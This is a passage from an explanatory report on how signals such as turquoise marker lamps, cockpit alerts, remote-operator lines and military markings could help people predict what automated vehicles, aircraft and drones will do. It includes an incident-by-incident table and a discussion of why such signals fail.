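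Countries have not yet agreed on an international rule. GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a June draft from an expert group on vehicle lighting, would make the lamps mandatory and forbid manual switching. In September, GTB produced a draft UN regulation that applies only to vehicles fitted with the lamps and tentatively lets countries ban the lamps.

### How other drivers react to the lamps

The best road data come from Mercedes itself. *ADS Marker Lamps* (Betz, Bohn and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in California in which five cars drove themselves at up to 40 miles per hour, sometimes with the lamps on and sometimes off.

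| Measure | Lamps off | Lamps on |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap to the car behind, in seconds | 1.69 | 1.65 |
| Average gap to the car behind, in feet | 48.4 | 49.5 |
| Aggressive acts by other drivers | 36 in 141 hours | 52 in 181 hours |

Betz and colleagues conclude that drivers kept further back when the lamps were on. The average gap was about a foot longer, but 0.04 seconds shorter. Dividing each distance by the matching time suggests that traffic was moving about 5 per cent faster when the lamps were on, which could explain the extra foot. A driver who has to brake suddenly needs time more than distance, and the difference in time was too small to matter much.

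The rates of aggressive acts, mostly cutting in or braking sharply in front of the test car, did not differ significantly with the lamps on or off. But such acts were so few that the true rate with the lamps on could be from about a quarter lower to 70 per cent higher than with them off. A similar test in Germany, at up to 95 kilometres an hour, found no difference in following distance just after the lamps came on. The test drivers noted five occasions when an overtaking car slowed down, apparently to look, and one when the driver behind took photographs.

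The Chinese carmaker Li Auto introduced blue exterior lights in 2022 to show that a driver-assistance system was on, and other companies copied them. Sixth Tone's *Out of the Blue* (2026) reports that China's industry ministry banned the lights on new models from 27 July 2026. A state-affiliated standards institute said other drivers were more likely to cut in front of cars with the lights or follow them closely. Zeng Qinglin, the general manager of a Chinese car brand, said drivers cut in on purpose because they assumed the system would brake.

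There were other reasons for the ban. Caixin's *China Bans Assisted Driving Indicator Lights Amid Safety Concerns* (2026) mentions light pollution, and TechNode's *China reportedly moves to bar blue ADAS lights* (2026) notes that blue was never a permitted colour for exterior lights. Sixth Tone gives no figures for the cutting in, so it is hard to know how common it was.

The Chinese and American reports may both be right. Few Californian drivers probably knew what a turquoise lamp meant, while Chinese drivers had four years to learn. A driver who cuts in because he knows the car behind will brake has understood the machine correctly and is taking advantage of it, so a better understanding of the signal won't stop him.

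The Chinese lights also appeared on Level 2 cars, which a person must supervise constantly. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, had warned about this. His *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves* argues that a police officer can no longer rely on the colour if cars that can't drive themselves also show it. Suppose nine cars show a similar lamp at Level 2 for every one that shows it at Level 3, and drivers are equally likely to fall asleep at either level. An officer who sees the lamp and a sleeping driver should then put the chance that the car is driving itself at only 10 per cent.

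In October 2026 China proposed blue-green lamps for cars with systems at Level 3 or above, and is taking comments until 19 December, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). The July ban did not apply to cars already on the road. If those cars keep their blue lights, people may have to tell blue from blue-green at night.

### Cockpit alerts after the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX that crashed as Lion Air flight 610 should have shown an alert when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only if the airline had bought an optional display, and Lion Air had not. When the US Federal Aviation Administration let the MAX fly again in November 2020, it required a working alert on every aircraft.

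The alert appears after about ten seconds of disagreement, so the crew of flight 610 would have seen it before MCAS first moved the stabiliser. It could have explained the shaking control column and the conflicting airspeeds. But it would not have shown that software was about to push the nose down, or how to stop it. Barshi and colleagues suggest that a prominent display of the system's mode could have provided this information.

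In December 2022 Congress also required the MAX to have an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings. Airlines have three years to modify their existing aircraft once regulators certify the MAX 10, the largest version. Shutting off a false warning frees pilots' attention, though it gives them no new information. Barshi and colleagues think the shaking of the control column may have kept the captain of flight 610 from fully noticing the forward pressure on it.

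### California's rules for driverless cars

Since July 2026, police in California have been able to send a driverless car's manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when the car appears to break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks the behaviour as dangerous (California DMV, *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements*, 2026). This process establishes who is responsible for the car, but far too late to help anyone predict what the car will do next.

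The emergency phone line is faster. The state law, as published by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires a remote human operator to answer within 30 seconds. The operator must be able to immobilise the car, move it as an emergency official directs, or let the official move it. An operator could also explain what the car is set to do. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers about 400 metres in 30 seconds, so the line is useful when a car is stuck at a junction but not when one is rolling towards an officer.

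Emergency officials can also declare an area closed to driverless cars. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the order. If the cars leave, firefighters at the scene have fewer vehicles whose movements they need to predict.

The DMV can also restrict a company's permit. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways on 11 November 2026, and that Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in every city.

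The rules may also produce better evidence about misreading. Companies must now report hard braking and miles travelled, which researchers need to work out why other drivers rear-end driverless cars. The notices will record what officers saw a car do and whether they thought it dangerous. If the form also asked what the officer had expected the car to do, the state would soon have many recorded examples of misreading.

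### Military markings and incident channels

Horowitz and Scharre proposed in *AI and International Stability* (2021) that states mark their autonomous military systems and agree on how those systems should behave when they meet. Their model was the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which required ships to use agreed signals to show their intentions.

A marking could show on sight that a craft has no human operator. A captain would then know that a sudden turn might be a software fault rather than something a person ordered. Rules of behaviour would help him more in predicting what the craft will do next. If every uncrewed boat had to stay 500 metres from other ships, he would know that one that came closer was either hostile or faulty, but not which.

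A machine's owner controls what its markings show, so a rival would find the signal from a light on the hull as hard to verify as the autonomy settings in RAND's war game.

A government can also explain an incident directly. After a summit with China in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. A government could use such a channel to say that a drone is out of control, or that nobody ordered an attack. Officials would need at least minutes to send the message and decide whether to believe it. That may be fast enough to stop a government from retaliating the next day, but it is too slow for a missile crew with one minute to decide.

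Belarus's warning to Poland in September 2025 was a message of this kind, but it did not show whether Russia had sent the drones deliberately.

### Incident by incident

The table covers the best signal for each incident, including signals that do not exist yet. The judgements in the last column are new and do not come from any official investigation. "Prevention" means preventing the misreading or correcting it in time.

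| Incident | Misreading | Signal that would have addressed it | Time and attention | Prevention, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas shuttle, 2017 | Wrong stopping place | Horn that sounds if a vehicle keeps approaching | 11 seconds, looking elsewhere | Likely: he could hear a horn without looking, and the truck could stop at once |
| Lion Air 610, 2018 | Cause of the trim movement never identified | Message naming the system at work and the switch that stops it | Minutes, but overloaded with alarms | Possible: another crew recovered once it noticed the trim |
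| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 2019 | Unclear | The same message | Minutes, but overloaded | Unlikely: the crew seem to have identified the trim problem |
| Cruise car, San Francisco, 2022 | Wrong next action | Spoken message that the car is moving to a safer place | Enough, though the officer had turned away | Likely: he was close enough to hear it |
| Waymo, Phoenix, 2024 | Possibly a fault seen in a purposeful act | Spoken message that the car is clearing the junction | Up to 30 seconds, watching | Possible: the officer may not have misread it |
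| Waymo, San Bruno, 2025 | Possibly the wrong author | Turquoise lamp | Ample | Likely: a lamp is easy to see at night |
| Waymos near motorcades, San Francisco | A stop taken for obedience | Light showing that the car has recognised an order | Enough before the car moves, very little afterwards | Possible: only if the software can tell an officer from an obstacle |
| Waymo at a police-controlled junction, 2026 | Obedience expected to last | The same light, going out | Seconds | Unlikely: whatever hid the officer from the car would probably hide the light from him |
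| Waymos in closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Workers may expect no traffic | Horn | Seconds, perhaps facing away | Unlikely: software that treats the lane as open has no reason to sound it |
| RAF Tornado, 2003 | Screen symbol taken as proof of a missile | Warning to the Tornado's crew that their transponder had failed | Patriot crew about a minute, Tornado crew probably longer | Possible: the aircrew could have alerted controllers |
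| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Wrong mode, on one account | Warning that "ready" allows automatic firing | Probably seconds | Possible: but useless if the staff meant to fire |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Airliner taken for an attacking fighter | Display showing climb or descent | Under five minutes, during a gun battle | Possible: but the crew already expected an attack |
| Drones over Poland, 2025 | Unknown | Broadcast of each drone's route and target | Minutes | Unlikely: Poland would have had no reason to trust it |
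| Drone over Lithuania, 2026 | Apparently a stray taken for an attack on Lithuania | The same broadcast | About 20 minutes | Unlikely: a drone with false position data would broadcast a false position |

No one was injured in the incidents where a signal is rated "likely" to have prevented the misreading. For the crashes and shootdowns that killed people, the rating is "possible" at best, because the crews had little time, were already dealing with too much information, or had strong reasons to expect an attack.

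A turquoise lamp is the relevant signal for only one incident in the table. The fatal incidents mostly required better information inside a cockpit or control room, where designers know who will see it and can train them.

These judgements probably overstate how much signals would have helped, because it is easy to design the right signal after an accident. A designer would have had to choose the horn before anyone knew that a truck would reverse into the shuttle. The horn would also sound in many harmless situations, and drivers might learn to ignore it.

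### Why signals can fail

A signal usually comes from the same software that decides what the machine will do, so if the software has misjudged the situation, the signal will be wrong or missing. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the Waymo that tried to pass a police traffic break in November 2026 had its turn signal on at one point. The signal was accurate, and the officers could have seen from it what the car was about to do, but not that the car had failed to recognise the roadblock. Failing to detect a person is more dangerous, because the car will then give no warning.

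A separate monitor could catch some of these errors, for example by switching off a "yielding" light whenever the car was not slowing fast enough to stop. The monitor would need its own sensors, or it might make the same error as the original system.

People can also fake signals. GTB's June draft would stop drivers from switching marker lamps on by hand, but anyone could fit similar lamps to an ordinary car, and Smith urges regulators to watch for this. An enemy who disguises an attack drone as a harmless one could gain far more than a prankster with fake lamps, so soldiers have good reason to distrust any marking that is easy to copy.

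Armed forces often need to hide what their machines will do. A lamp on a drone would help an enemy find it, and broadcasting its route would help the enemy shoot it down. States might accept these signals on peacetime patrols, when they want to avoid accidents, but they would probably switch them off as a crisis worsened, which is when misreading is most dangerous.

Every signal also takes attention from something else. Some Chinese carmakers put the blue lights inside the turn lamps, so the turn signals sometimes glowed blue, and a new light with little meaning interfered with a signal everybody understood. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026) describes a proposed remedy in which the marker lamp stays steady but turns off on the side where the car is indicating.

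### Slower, earlier and more familiar behaviour

Designers can also give people more time. In the earlier example, the woman in the road is at first 90 per cent sure that a car 30 metres away will yield, although it will not. The table adds a warning light and a lower speed to that example. Each half-second of watching still halves her odds that the car will yield.

| Situation | Her belief that the car will yield, at the last useful moment, if she watches throughout | The same, if she looks at her phone for the first second |
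|---|---|---|
| No signal, 10 metres per second | 36% | 69% |
| Warning light during the first second only, 10 metres per second | 3% | 69% |
| No signal, 7 metres per second | 9% | 27% |

The warning light in this example is 20 times as likely to appear on a car that will not stop as on one that will. She learns about as much from seeing it as from watching the car for two seconds, but it does not help her if she is looking at her phone. Slowing the car helps her whether or not she sees the light, and would help even if the software had failed to detect her. If the software detected her late, the slower car could stop in half the distance.

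The table probably overstates the benefit of slowing down, because people tend to take low speed as a sign that a car is yielding. Unlike a light, slowing down also makes every journey longer.

Earlier braking can make a car's failure to brake easier to notice. The drivers on the test track could not tell that their car was ignoring the obstacle until about one or two seconds before they reached it. If the car normally braked at a gentle 3 metres per second every second, it would have to begin

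$$\frac{19.4}{2\times 3}\approx 3.2\text{ seconds}$$

before the obstacle. Their own car's steady speed would then have looked wrong almost as soon as the car in front moved out of the way. This works only if the car nearly always brakes gently and its drivers have had time to get used to it. A car that often brakes late for good reasons would teach them to wait.

Machines can also behave as people already expect. For example, Boeing decided to let pilots override MCAS by pulling back on the control column, which they are likely to do anyway when the nose drops. A crew that has never heard of MCAS could therefore keep control of the aircraft.

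It is hard to make a driverless car behave as everyone expects, because some people expect it to drive like a person and others expect it to be extremely cautious. If it copies human drivers in one way, people may assume that it resembles them in other ways, such as remembering a police officer's hand signal. Designers could start with situations where nearly everyone expects the same thing, such as a closed road or a raised hand.

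None of this will persuade an enemy to make its drones easier to interpret, but distance can still give a radar crew more time. If two countries kept their drones at least 20 kilometres from a border, a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour would take almost seven minutes to reach the border after crossing that limit. The crew could use that time to contact the other side or launch a fighter, though they still wouldn't know whether the drone was lost or attacking.
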